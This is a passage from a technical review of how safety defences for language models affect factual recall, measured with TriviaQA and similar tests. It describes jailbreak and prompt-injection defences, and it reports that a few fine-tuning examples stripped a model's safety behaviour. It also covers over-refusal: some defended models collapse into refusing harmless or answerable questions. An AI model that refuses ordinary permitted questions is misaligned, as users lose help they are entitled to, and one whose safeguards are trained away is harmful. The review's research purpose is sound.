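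Zheng and colleagues found the same thing with safety training. After they trained Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that gave it an obedient new identity, its safety score on a set of harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals brought it back to about 99%.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied how facts can disappear and return. They trained a model on two groups of fictional people, A and B, and then on new people whose answers resembled those for group B. Recall of group A collapsed, then partly recovered as training on the new people continued, even though that training never included group A. Recall then declined slowly and did not recover again.

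They traced the collapse with a much simpler model, in which each fact has an internal representation $h$. Early in the new training, every old fact $a$ moves in nearly the same direction:

$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} \approx -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how much structure the facts share, and $\bar{\delta}$ is the average error signal from the new facts. This common shift pushes the model towards the new kind of answer, so it stops giving the old ones. But the old facts keep their positions relative to one another, so the model can still tell them apart. Once the model has learned the new facts, a standard component that rescales its activations causes the shift to shrink, and the old answers return. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact build up and cause the lasting loss. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update brought old facts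 back.

A single TriviaQA run after safety training could measure a model at any point along such a curve. The effects of safety training probably differ in size from these, since both experiments taught models thousands of new facts and most safety training does not. Whether a fact is lost or only hidden, the assistant can't give it to users, so a lower score means a less useful assistant in both cases. The distinction matters for developers, who may be able to restore hidden facts with a little more training. It matters most for unlearning, where a dangerous fact that is only hidden could come back.

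### Losses that a steady score can miss

TriviaQA's questions tend to ask about facts that appear often in web text. Kandpal and colleagues estimated how often each fact appeared in a model's training data by counting the documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. For the question of which city Dante was born in, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The count is rough, because when they checked 300 such documents by hand, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information.

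Even so, the number of relevant documents predicted accuracy well. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. Most TriviaQA questions concern facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, so obscure facts, on which models are weakest, make up only a small part of the score.

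The retraining experiment described earlier and a comparison with people both suggest that question difficulty alone doesn't explain models' lower accuracy on rare facts. On Natural Questions, human annotators who were given the relevant text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where models were least accurate.

In newer models, rarity affects recall more than storage. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. If a defence makes all facts a little harder to recall, the model will probably fail on rare ones first, although none of these experiments tested a defence.

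Damage to one field can also disappear in the average. If subject $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the questions and accuracy on it changes by $\Delta_g$, the overall change is

$$\Delta = \sum_g w_g\,\Delta_g$$

Suppose chemistry makes up 2% of a quiz, and a defence against chemical-weapons questions halves the model's accuracy on chemistry from 70% to 35%. The overall score falls by 0.7 points, which most readers would treat as noise. A sample of 500 questions would include about ten on chemistry, so the model would get three or four more questions wrong. If the defence also made replies slightly tidier and raised accuracy on everything else by one point, the overall score would go up.

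A quiz also usually tests each fact in only one direction. Calderon and colleagues found that rewording a question had no significant effect, but that its direction made a difference. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question asked for the item that came later in the original text, and 74% when it asked for the one that came first. For example, a model may be able to name the band that played its first show at a certain club, but not the club where that band played its first show. A correct trivia answer is good evidence that the model has kept the fact, but weaker evidence that it can use the fact in other ways.

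### Overlap and contamination

Scores can also stay high because the model has seen the questions before. One way this happens is when researchers train a model on TriviaQA's own training set, as Roberts and colleagues did with T5. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (2020) points out that the common training and test sets come from a random split. They contain no exact duplicates, but a random split can put one version of a question in the training set and another in the test set. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces the study's estimates that 71.7% of TriviaQA's test answers also occur as training answers and 33.6% of its test questions overlap with a training question.

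Test questions that also appear in the training data are a more serious problem than test answers that do. A model can get a repeated question right by repeating what it learned in the final round of training, whereas an answer such as "Paris" can fit many unrelated questions. If a defence's safety training included ordinary question-answering data to preserve usefulness, and some of those questions came from TriviaQA, the TriviaQA score could stay the same or even rise while other knowledge declined. The training experiment by Ma and Hewitt shows how large that rise can be.

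Contamination occurs when test questions appear in the text a model is first trained on. TriviaQA is particularly exposed because its questions came from public trivia websites. Developers can search for copies, but the searches miss a lot. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open models, looked for runs of eight tokens shared between training documents and benchmark questions, and removed matches for the 18 benchmarks it reports. It found little contamination, but notes that its method cannot detect paraphrased or translated questions.

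Contamination distorts a comparison of one model with the defence on and off less than it distorts a ranking of different models, because it raises the model's score in both conditions. But it may make the test less sensitive, because a model that has seen a question and its answer together many times might keep giving that answer after losing the ability to use the same fact elsewhere.

### The ceiling, and harder tests

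*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), the OpenAI paper that introduced a harder test called SimpleQA, already described TriviaQA as "saturated", meaning that strong models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. Ma and Hewitt measured GPT-5.2, since overtaken by newer models, at 90.8%, or 91.5% when they told it to think step by step. On questions with answers longer than one token, Sok and colleagues tested open models from 2024 and 2025 and found 90.9% for Llama 3.1 70B, 83.2% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 83.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The answer key also contains errors, so scores have little room to rise above 91%.

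A ceiling matters less when checking a defence than when ranking models, because the check is for a drop in score, and a model at 91% has plenty of room to drop. However, a strong model may have learned most of these answers so well that it would still get them right after moderate damage. Developers of new models now tend to prefer harder tests. DeepSeek's report on one of its recent models, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), lists six tests of world knowledge, including SimpleQA Verified, but not TriviaQA.

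Three of the newer tests suit a closed-book check, and they are hard for different reasons. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) contains 1,000 questions that its creators selected from SimpleQA's 4,326 and edited, partly because some of the original answers were wrong. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 57.9% on this test at its highest reasoning effort and 45.0% without reasoning, while the best competing model scored 75.6%. Reasoning changed DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by about 13 points, which is another reason to keep that setting the same with the defence on and off.

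FACTS Parametric, the closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), has 2,104 questions about things that many users want to know. It includes only questions that models found difficult and whose answers Wikipedia supports, so the facts were probably in a model's training data. Each question either asks about a fact that doesn't change or specifies a date, which avoids the outdated answers in TriviaQA. Half of the questions are private, which should limit contamination.

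The third test, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), puts the most weight on whether a model admits ignorance. Its main index adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, and gives nothing for declining to answer. When the test came out in November 2025, only three leading models scored above zero. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining questions, or about half of the whole test.

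Plain accuracy on TriviaQA counts a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same way, so it can't show this difference. But an index like this one may rise while the model gives fewer correct answers, so it can hide over-refusal, much as aiXamine's accuracy over attempted questions can. A defence paper that used such a test would need to report correct, wrong and declined answers separately.

Harder questions can also fail to reveal lost knowledge, because smaller models answer so few of them correctly to begin with. *Think Twice* (2026) tested small open models on TriviaQA and SimpleQA Verified, and none of them reached 7% on SimpleQA Verified, including one that scored 70% on TriviaQA. GPT-OSS-20B got 3.5% on the original SimpleQA. When a score is that low, a defence could do serious damage and barely change it. Many defence papers test models with around 8 billion parameters, and TriviaQA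 is still a better test for those. Llama 3.1 8B scores 77% on it, so its score can rise or fall noticeably. For the strongest models, SimpleQA Verified or FACTS Parametric would be more likely to show a loss of less familiar facts.

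## What have factual tests found when a defence changes the model's weights?

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model, to rank instructions by their source. The developer's system message ranks highest, followed by the user's messages and then text from tools such as a web search. If a web page tells the model to email the user's conversation to a stranger, the trained model should ignore that line and answer the user's question.

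The training data covered two situations. When a low-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher one, the model learned to answer as if it had not seen the low-ranked one, or to refuse if it could not proceed. When the instructions were compatible, the researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across different ranks and trained the model to respond as if it had received the whole request at once. Robustness improved on all the main attack tests, by up to 63%, and also improved against jailbreaks, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data.

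The evidence on general ability is a single sentence that describes results on TriviaQA, LAMBADA and HellaSwag (a multiple-choice test of common sense) as "comparable". It gives no scores, so a reader can't tell whether the gap is half a point or three. The abstract mentions "minimal degradations", but the main text says that the method does not degrade generic capabilities.

Wallace and colleagues compared their model with a baseline copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo that they had fine-tuned in a similar way, but only on ordinary capability data. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the instruction-ranking examples, but it doesn't show whether the fine-tuning as a whole made the model lose knowledge, since both copies could have lost the same facts.

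Their over-refusal tests did show losses on two tasks. One asked harmless questions about the system message, such as whether the model had a browser tool. The other wrapped harmless requests in text from known jailbreaks. The researchers designed both tasks to target cases where this training was most likely to hurt performance, and they expected no noticeable loss in typical use. A trivia question contains no conflicting instructions and looks nothing like an attack, so it is unlikely to trigger the trained behaviour. The trivia result therefore supports only the claim that the extra training did no large damage to recall.

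### Unlearning one person at a time

Unlearning is harder to check with a factual test, because it is supposed to remove facts. The task in RWKU, a benchmark from Jin and colleagues, is to make a model forget one famous person without harming anything else. After forgetting Stephen King, for example, the model shouldn't know who wrote *The Shining*, but it should still know who played Jack Torrance in the film. Jin and colleagues call the second kind of fact a neighbour. They found neighbours by following links from each person's Wikipedia page and wrote 11,379 questions about them.

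Neighbour questions reveal damage to knowledge close to the target. To detect damage further away, the benchmark includes five general tests and uses TriviaQA to test "factuality". Jin and colleagues include it because unlearning negates knowledge the model had acquired, so other facts might also be lost. They describe the test as six-shot, although the prompt they print has five solved examples. The prompt contains no documents, so the test is closed-book. They grade replies by token F1.

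The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, averaged over 100 people. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training objective, making true text about the person less likely. NPO (negative preference optimization) does the same, but its updates shrink as the text becomes less likely. DPO (direct preference optimization) here trains the model to prefer an invented biography to the true one. Rejection tuning trains the model to answer questions about the person with some version of "I do not know". Representation engineering leaves the weights unchanged and steers the model's internal activations while it writes.

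| Method | Questions about the person (lower is better) | Neighbours | MMLU | TriviaQA F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 90.7 | 65.7 | 53.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 79.0 | 64.9 | 52.5 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 | 64.8 | 41.2 |
| DPO | 41.9 | 55.2 | 64.1 | 25.8 |
| Rejection tuning | 33.1 | 67.4 | 65.4 | 59.3 |
| Representation engineering | 34.8 | 42.6 | 64.8 | 17.9 |

MMLU scores never change by more than 1.6 points, while TriviaQA scores range from 17.9 to 59.3. On MMLU alone, all five methods would appear to do almost no damage. Part of the reason is that RWKU scores MMLU by checking which of the four options the model assigns the highest probability, so the model doesn't have to write anything. On TriviaQA it has to produce the answer itself, and F1 depends on how it words the reply.

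The drop under DPO looks like real harm. Jin and colleagues attribute it to training on invented facts, which encourages the model to make things up elsewhere. The neighbour score also fell by 35 points.

The drop under representation engineering is harder to interpret. In one of the paper's examples, the steered model was asked which reality show Mark Cuban is known for. It answered "Shark Tank!" and then explained the programme. After the usual clean-up, that reply has 23 words, of which two match the answer, so its F1 is only 0.16 even though it is correct. If the model gave similarly long answers on TriviaQA, it could have lost most of its score without losing any facts. But it probably did lose some facts, or at least the ability to state them, because its score on the neighbour questions fell by more than half, and Jin and colleagues graded those by recall, which doesn't penalise extra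 words.

The unmodified models' scores show how much F1 depends on answer style. Mistral 7B beat Llama 2 7B on MMLU, by 57.1 to 42.8, and on recall-graded questions about famous people, by 52.1 to 46.9, but its TriviaQA F1 was only 20.0, against 41.5 for Llama 2. Longer replies would explain this. TriviaQA F1 is close to useless for a model like Phi-3 Mini, which started at 15.1 and stayed between 15.0 and 15.4 after every method that changed its weights, including one that lowered its neighbour score from 58.3 to 40.1.

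### Why the score can rise after unlearning

Rejection tuning, which taught Llama 3 to say "I do not know" about Stephen King, raised the model's TriviaQA score by almost six points. This training can't have taught it any trivia, so the higher score must have another cause.

The most likely explanation is that the replies became shorter. One of the paper's fill-in-the-blank questions asks for the Pennsylvania city where Mark Cuban was born. Before unlearning, Llama 3 repeated the whole sentence, including his date of birth. After rejection tuning, which was supposed to make it forget this fact, it wrote only "Pittsburgh". Both replies are correct, but the first has an F1 score of 0.17 and the second has a score of 1. A fluency measure based on the variety of word sequences also fell, from 705.8 to 588.1, as expected if replies became shorter and more uniform.

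Rejection tuning made the model much less useful near the target, and its score on neighbour questions fell from 85.3 to 45.6. When the neighbour facts were tested as blanks to fill in, the score fell only from 95.6 to 86.9, so the model retained most of them and was apparently declining to answer direct questions. Someone who looked only at the TriviaQA score would have concluded that the tuning improved the model.

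Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RULE*, tried to make refusals more precise. They first trained the model to refuse questions about the target person. They then used reinforcement learning on those questions and on lookalikes that replaced the target's name with another (J.K. Rowling instead of Stephen King, for example). They rewarded the model for refusing the original questions and for answering the lookalikes much as it did before unlearning. They tested Llama 3 8B Instruct on RWKU.

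| Method | Questions about the person (lower is better) | Neighbours | TriviaQA F1 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 87.6 | 53.7 | 36.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 | 49.6 | 37.6 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 75.1 | 56.7 | 36.0 |
| RULE | 27.7 | 73.7 | 54.8 | 50.5 |

RULE's 1.1-point gain on TriviaQA is best read as no change, because RWKU draws only 100 TriviaQA questions for each person. If every run used the same 100, averaging over many people would not remove the error from the choice of questions. RULE caused the most forgetting and distant facts seem to have survived, but its neighbour score still fell by 14 points.

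NPO has the best TriviaQA score in the table, but an automated judge rated the readability of its replies about the forgotten person at 39.9, down from 94.0 for the original model. After NPO, the model sometimes wrote so badly about this person that it was nearly unusable on that topic. TriviaQA couldn't detect the problem because its questions cover other topics.

The two papers also report conflicting results for NPO. In Jin and colleagues' experiments it lowered TriviaQA F1 from 53.5 to 41.2, while in Zhang and colleagues' it raised the score from 53.7 to 56.7. The starting model and the benchmark were the same, so the difference presumably comes from the training settings. Jin and colleagues also got 54.0 when they ran NPO with LoRA, a form of training that takes less compute because it adds small matrices to a model and leaves its original weights fixed. One trivia score therefore cannot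 establish that NPO preserves factual knowledge, because it measures only one trained model.

That LoRA run had also barely unlearned anything, as its score on questions about the person fell only from 79.6 to 69.7. A method that does nothing will leave the model's trivia score unchanged, so a steady score is evidence for a defence only if the same model, with the same settings, also passed the safety test.

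### Training a model on false facts

Some unlearning methods teach the model a substitute for each fact it should forget, for instance that Stephen King was born in Beijing. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, examined what this does to everything else the model knows. To compare methods that forget different amounts, they divide the accuracy lost on facts the model should keep, $\Delta_r$, by the accuracy lost on facts it should forget, $\Delta_f$:

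$$C_r = \frac{\Delta_r}{\Delta_f}$$

On Llama 3 8B, gradient ascent removed 45.5 points of unwanted knowledge and 12.8 points of wanted knowledge, or 0.28 points of wanted knowledge for each point of unwanted knowledge. Plain training on false passages removed 1.30 points of wanted knowledge for each point of unwanted knowledge.

One suspected cause is that the false passages contradict one another. If a program invents each passage separately, King may be born in Beijing in one and in Tokyo in another. Ye and colleagues computed the direction in which each passage pushes the model's weights. Nearly half of the pairs of false passages pushed against each other, compared with fewer than 10% of pairs of true ones. They then wrote one consistent false biography per person, generated 500 passages from it, and replaced any that didn't match it.

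| Training data | Facts to forget (lower is better) | Facts to keep | MMLU | TriviaQA F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original false passages | 0.488 | 0.572 | 0.634 | 0.475 |
| Consistent false passages | 0.376 | 0.566 | 0.623 | 0.441 |

The paper describes this as stronger forgetting without damaging unrelated knowledge. The steady scores in the third column support that, but TriviaQA fell by 3.4 points, which suggests some damage further from the target. The scores in that column are steady only because most of the harm had already happened. The original model scored 0.921 on those facts.

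Ye and colleagues don't report a TriviaQA score for the original model. Jin and colleagues, whose code Ye's team built on, measured 53.5 for the same model, so counterfactual training probably lowered the score by 6 to 9 points. A baseline from the same run would have given a more precise estimate and required very little extra computing. Ye and colleagues call TriviaQA a test of text comprehension, but RWKU's prompt doesn't include a passage to read.

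### TruthfulQA measures something else

Despite their similar names, TruthfulQA and TriviaQA measure different things. TruthfulQA uses questions that many people answer with a popular misconception to test whether a model repeats it. Declining to answer can be correct on TruthfulQA, but it never earns credit on TriviaQA. One solved example in RWKU's TruthfulQA prompt answers a question about the square root of banana with "I have no comment."

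A defence that makes a model more reluctant to answer can therefore raise its TruthfulQA score. RULE raised the score from 36.4 to 50.5, while the model's TriviaQA score barely changed and its knowledge of neighbouring topics got worse. Zhang and colleagues link the gain to the model's ability to refuse questions about things it doesn't know. They count this as an improvement, and for some purposes it may be, but the higher score isn't evidence that the model kept its factual knowledge.

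Ye and colleagues ran into a similar problem with HaluEval, a benchmark of invented answers. Rejection tuning raised Llama 3's score for avoiding hallucination from 0.708 to 0.851, and a version of DPO that rewards refusals raised it to 0.918. They suspect that over-refusal gave these models an unintended advantage. But training on false passages lowered the score to 0.382, which suggests that the model had acquired a general tendency to make things up, something TriviaQA accuracy can't isolate.

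Refusal training doesn't always raise TruthfulQA and HaluEval scores. In Jin and colleagues' tests, rejection tuning lowered the TruthfulQA score slightly, from 36.8 to 34.9, and on Mistral 7B it also lowered the HaluEval score. So TruthfulQA doesn't reliably detect refusals, and it doesn't measure retained knowledge either.

### Defences that change internal representations

Another family of defences retrains a model so that harmful requests produce different internal activations, which makes it hard for the model to continue with a harmful answer. The best known is circuit breaking. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, give its training objective in a form close to this:

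$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\lVert h_{\text{safe}} - h'_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2 + \beta\,\max\bigl(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{harm}}, h'_{\text{harm}})\bigr)$$

Here $h$ is the original model's activation on a piece of text and $h'$ is the retrained model's. The first term penalises any change on ordinary text, which is why one would expect trivia answers to survive. The second term pushes the activations for harmful text away from their old direction, and drops to zero once the new activation is at right angles to the old one.

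RepBend, a later method, replaces the second term with a plain distance, which has no upper limit. Simko and colleagues point out that training can therefore keep increasing the distance unless someone stops it at the right moment. Their own method, Triplet, also uses distances but adds a margin, beyond which more distance no longer improves the training loss. They tested all three methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct, using the official releases of circuit breakers and RepBend.

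| Test | What the model does | No defence | Circuit breakers | RepBend | Triplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Writes a solution | 75.4 | 75.4 | 49.1 | 74.3 |
| TruthfulQA, generated | Writes an answer | 46.4 | 48.2 | 2.1 | 45.7 |
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | Chooses an option | 36.2 | 37.0 | 41.0 | 40.8 |
| TruthfulQA, MC2 | Weighs the options | 51.7 | 51.6 | 60.1 | 55.4 |
| MMLU | Chooses an option | 63.7 | 63.6 | 60.3 | 63.9 |
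| HellaSwag | Chooses an option | 57.8 | 57.5 | 60.6 | 59.6 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | Chooses an option | 81.6 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 81.3 |

RepBend's scores collapse on the two tests where the model has to write its answers, but its average across the five multiple-choice scores rises from 58.2 to 60.6. Reporting only those five scores would have made RepBend appear to improve the model slightly. Simko and colleagues give examples of maths problems that the RepBend model fails to answer, and they suspect that it overfitted to the safety objective.

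The Triplet paper explains the multiple-choice gains on TruthfulQA differently, suggesting that a model trained to reject harmful content may also reject false content, since falsehoods are often harmful. That could be right for the Triplet model, which gained on MC1 and MC2 and lost less than a point on written answers. It is hard to believe for RepBend, which gets 2% when it has to answer in its own words and so hasn't become more truthful in any way a user would notice.

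These results come from researchers testing a rival's method, and RepBend might do better with a different prompt format. Still, circuit breakers barely changed the model's scores on the same tests. RepBend lowered scores more but was only slightly safer than circuit breakers. One strong automated attack succeeded 52.5% of the time with no defence, 13.8% with circuit breakers and 11.3% with RepBend.

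None of these tests was TriviaQA. Closed-book trivia requires the model to write an answer, so it would very probably have exposed a failure like RepBend's. This is an advantage over MMLU, although both test knowledge.

### Scores too low to be ignorance

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning*, train a model to reason about safety before it answers. The model first summarises what the user wants, then states whether the request falls into a harmful category such as violence or privacy violation, and then refuses or helps. The training set starts from 4,994 harmful requests.

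Yang and colleagues warn that training on refusals alone could teach the model to reject every request, so they add ordinary requests from Dolly-15k, a public collection of instructions. They pair each request with the answer the model gave before training, preceded by a short safety analysis. The model then practises working through the analysis and still helping.

The RULE paper tests what happens without suitable examples of this kind by replacing the lookalike questions with material about a different famous person. The neighbour score was 23.6, compared with 73.7 for the full method, and the paper describes the result as a collapse into universal refusal. The model had probably learned the wrong rule about when to answer, rather than lost two-thirds of those facts.

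The score on a free-answer test can't distinguish lost knowledge from refusal, because a model that gets every answer wrong and a model that refuses every question both score zero. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing gives a score of about 25%, so lost knowledge can't explain a score well below that. Either the model isn't choosing an option, or the grader isn't recognising its choice.

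The undefended Mistral 7B's 18% on USEBench is an example of this. Random guessing would get about 142 of the 570 exam questions right, give or take 10, but the model got only about 103, so the score alone was a sign of the formatting problem.

This clue is available only when the model writes its choice. If the program instead compares the probabilities of the four options, as RWKU does for MMLU, a model that would refuse every question still gets a normal-looking score. This method is useful for checking whether the model kept its knowledge, but it doesn't detect refusals.

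Yang and colleagues' method also creates a grading problem. A model that has learned the format will put a safety analysis before every answer, including answers to trivia questions. Exact match and token F1 would penalise this extra text just as they penalise an added disclaimer.

### Changes too small to flip an answer

A defence can also change a model without changing its accuracy. Suppose a model gives the correct first word of an answer a probability of 90% before a defence and 55% after it. If the evaluator always takes the most probable word, the answer and the score stay the same. But the model is now much closer to getting the question wrong, and might do so if the question were worded slightly differently.

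Simko and colleagues' training objective includes a quantity that would register this. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the original model's probabilities $p$ for each possible next token $v$ with the defended model's probabilities $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they move apart. In the example, if a single wrong word takes up the remaining probability, the divergence is about 0.29, even though accuracy hasn't changed. Simko and colleagues use it during training to penalise drift on harmless prompts. An evaluator with access to both models' probabilities could compute the same figure on a few hundred trivia questions, and would learn something from every question, not just those where the answer changed.

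A value near zero would be strong evidence that the defence left ordinary answers alone. A large value is more ambiguous because it may reflect only a change of style. For example, rejection tuning shortened Llama 3's reply about Mark Cuban's birthplace from a full sentence to the single word "Pittsburgh". The probabilities must have changed a great deal, but the answer was still correct.

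## What happens to a trivia question when the defence changes the input?

A defence that changes the input leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a lower trivia score can't mean that the model has lost any facts. The defence may have garbled the question or added text that distracted the model. The model may also have refused to answer, or given the right answer in a form that the grader didn't accept.

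A trivia quiz therefore mostly tests whether the question is still usable when it reaches the model. A drop in accuracy matters to users just as much as one caused by changing the model itself, but it should be easier to fix, because the developer can adjust the rewriting step without retraining.

The measurements discussed here come from MMLU, GSM8K, IFEval, AlpacaEval and WebQ, a set of open questions that is the closest of the five to TriviaQA. None come from TriviaQA itself, so the effect on it has to be inferred from how each defence works and how it changed results on the other tests.

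### One question in seven forms

The table shows what a model might receive when a user asks the Lloyd Webber question, whose answer is *Sunset Boulevard*. The paraphrase and the reconstructed prompt are invented examples of what a second model might write.

| Defence | Text the model receives |
|---|---|
| None | Which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10th December 1993? |
| Added safety prompt | Remember to be a responsible assistant and avoid harmful content. Which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10th December 1993? |
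| Paraphrase | What Lloyd Webber show had its American debut on December 10, 1993? |
| Retokenization | Wh·ich Ll·oyd We·b·ber mus·ical prem·ier·ed in the US on 10·th Dec·ember 199·3? |
| Random characters (SmoothLLM) | Which Lloyd Wekber mus;cal premie4ed in the US on 1Zth Decembqr 199E? |
| Back-translation | Name a famous street in Los Angeles. |
| Base64 encoding | V2hpY2ggTGxveWQgV2ViYmVy… (92 characters in all) |

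The answer depends mostly on a few words in the question. "Lloyd Webber" and "musical" narrow it to a short list of shows, and the date identifies one of them. Removing "which" and "the" would do no harm. But if 1993 became 1996, the question would still read well, and the best answer would be *Whistle Down the Wind*, which opened in Washington that December.

A garbled name is often easier to repair than a garbled number. A model that reads "Lloyd Wekber" next to "musical" can probably tell that the name should be "Lloyd Webber". But some changes to names don't look like mistakes, such as a one-letter change that turns "Manet" into "Monet".

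Adding a safety prompt, retokenizing the question or encoding it in Base64 preserves every letter, so a capable enough model could recover the question exactly. Random character changes, back-translation and careless paraphrasing can destroy information, and then a more capable model can guess the original question more accurately but can't be certain of it.

### Added text, paraphrases and broken tokens

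Adding a safety prompt usually has little effect on recent models' accuracy. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences on 570 MMLU questions and on GSM8K. Adding a reminder to behave responsibly lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score from 65.6 to 63.7, a difference of 11 questions. Llama 3.1 70B lost 1.4 points on MMLU and none on GSM8K.

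ICD, the defence that adds sample refusals, lowered the 8B model's MMLU score by 6.7 points and the 70B model's by 1.2, far smaller drops than Llama 2 had in the tests by Mai and colleagues. The two studies used different prompts and grading, but newer models do seem better at ignoring the extra text.

The wording of the added text can still cause refusals. Zhang, Li and colleagues built a defence in which a small model writes a custom safety instruction for each prompt. Given an arithmetic problem about children following an ice-cream truck, a version of this model trained without harmless examples wrote a warning about an attempted jailbreak. Llama 3.1 70B solved the problem without the warning but refused to answer with it.

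Paraphrasing uses a second model to reword the prompt before the main model reads it. This is meant to keep an ordinary request intact but remove the strange strings of text that many automated jailbreaks rely on. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 Turbo for the rewording. It cut the success rate of one such attack on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, but also lowered AlpacaEval scores by about 10% for two models and 15% for a third.

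They suspect that part of this drop came from GPT-3.5 Turbo occasionally answering the prompt instead of rewording it. When this happened, Vicuna received the answer as if it were a user's message and replied by thanking the user for the information.

If the paraphraser answers a trivia question instead of rewording it, the score could rise. Suppose it turns the Lloyd Webber question into "*Sunset Boulevard* premiered in the US on 10 December 1993." If the main model repeats the title while thanking the user, its reply passes containment match even though the model didn't recall the answer itself. The score would then partly measure the paraphraser's recall.

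A faithful paraphrase probably does little harm to recall, since Calderon and colleagues found that rewording a question had no significant effect. A loose paraphrase can do more harm because it may change which answers are correct. "Which Lloyd Webber musical was on in the US in December 1993?" looks close to the original, but it has several correct answers, since *Cats* and *The Phantom of the Opera* were both running on Broadway at the time. The answer key accepts only one.

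Retokenization splits the prompt into different tokens without changing any letters. A tokenizer normally builds words by merging letters into longer pieces. This defence skips some of the merges at random, so "studying" might be split into "study" and "ing". An attack that depends on an exact sequence of tokens may then fail. When Jain and colleagues skipped 40% of the merges, Vicuna's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 54.4% to 47.6%, and Guanaco's fell from 53.2% to 48.9%.

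Zhang, Li and colleagues found a much larger loss on MMLU, where retokenization lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 65.6 to 41.4. This is surprising because retokenization keeps every letter. One possible reason is that a model links facts to a name's usual tokens, so splitting the name differently makes it a weaker cue. If so, accuracy on closed-book trivia would probably fall too, because the names in the question are often the only cues to the answer.

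### Guessing the question from the answer

In back-translation, the model first answers the prompt as usual, then a second model reads only the answer and guesses what prompt could have produced it. The first model then receives this reconstructed prompt. A jailbreak's disguise usually doesn't appear in the reply, so the reconstructed prompt should state the harmful request plainly, and the first model should refuse it.

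In *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested nine defences on up to eleven models. ("SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey paper.) To measure utility, they used 50 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, 50 from TruthfulQA, and prompts from two instruction-following tests, including IFEval. The table gives changes in percentage points for five open models, which answered 73.8% of the multiple-choice questions correctly with no defence.

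| Defence | Multiple choice | Refusals on multiple choice | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO (adds an optimised safety text) | −1.8 | +0.4 | −7.2 |
| SmoothLLM | +1.4 | +0.2 | −13.9 |
| Input filter | −55.2 | −0.4 | −45.6 |
| Back-translation | −58.7 | +10.9 | −39.2 |

Back-translation did even more damage on six closed models, where multiple-choice accuracy fell by 78.5 points, from 89.2% to 10.7%. Refusals rose by only 5.3 points, so they can explain only a small part of the loss. Lost knowledge can't explain it either, since the models' weights were the same.

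The likely explanation is how the defence was configured. A back-translation defence can use the reconstructed prompt only as a check, returning the original answer unless the model refuses that prompt. But Hong and colleagues note that their version "returns transformed response when configured", which suggests that users got the model's reply to the reconstructed prompt instead. If the original reply was just "C", a second model could not reconstruct the exam question from it.

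This problem would be milder for trivia. A bare reply of "Sunset Boulevard" could answer a question about a street or a film as easily as one about a musical. A full sentence mentioning Lloyd Webber and the date would make the question much easier to reconstruct. Trivia tests often require the model to reply with only a name, which makes the defence look worse than it would in conversation. But longer replies don't solve the problem, because IFEval scores on the closed models also fell by 60 points.

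The input filter's losses have a simpler cause. Its code replaces the whole prompt with "[REDACTED]" unless the prompt contains a typical refusal phrase, such as "I cannot". A normal trivia question contains no such phrase, so the model would receive only "[REDACTED]". Hong and colleagues describe the filter as a deliberately conservative baseline and acknowledge that it can block text containing none of its listed keywords. The large loss is specific to this code, since a filter that redacted only dangerous words would leave almost every trivia question unchanged.

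### Random characters and a vote

SmoothLLM relies on the fragility of some jailbreaks. Attackers can use an optimisation program to find a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request, but the string often stops working if a few characters change. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found that changing 10% of the characters could cut an attack's success rate below 1%.

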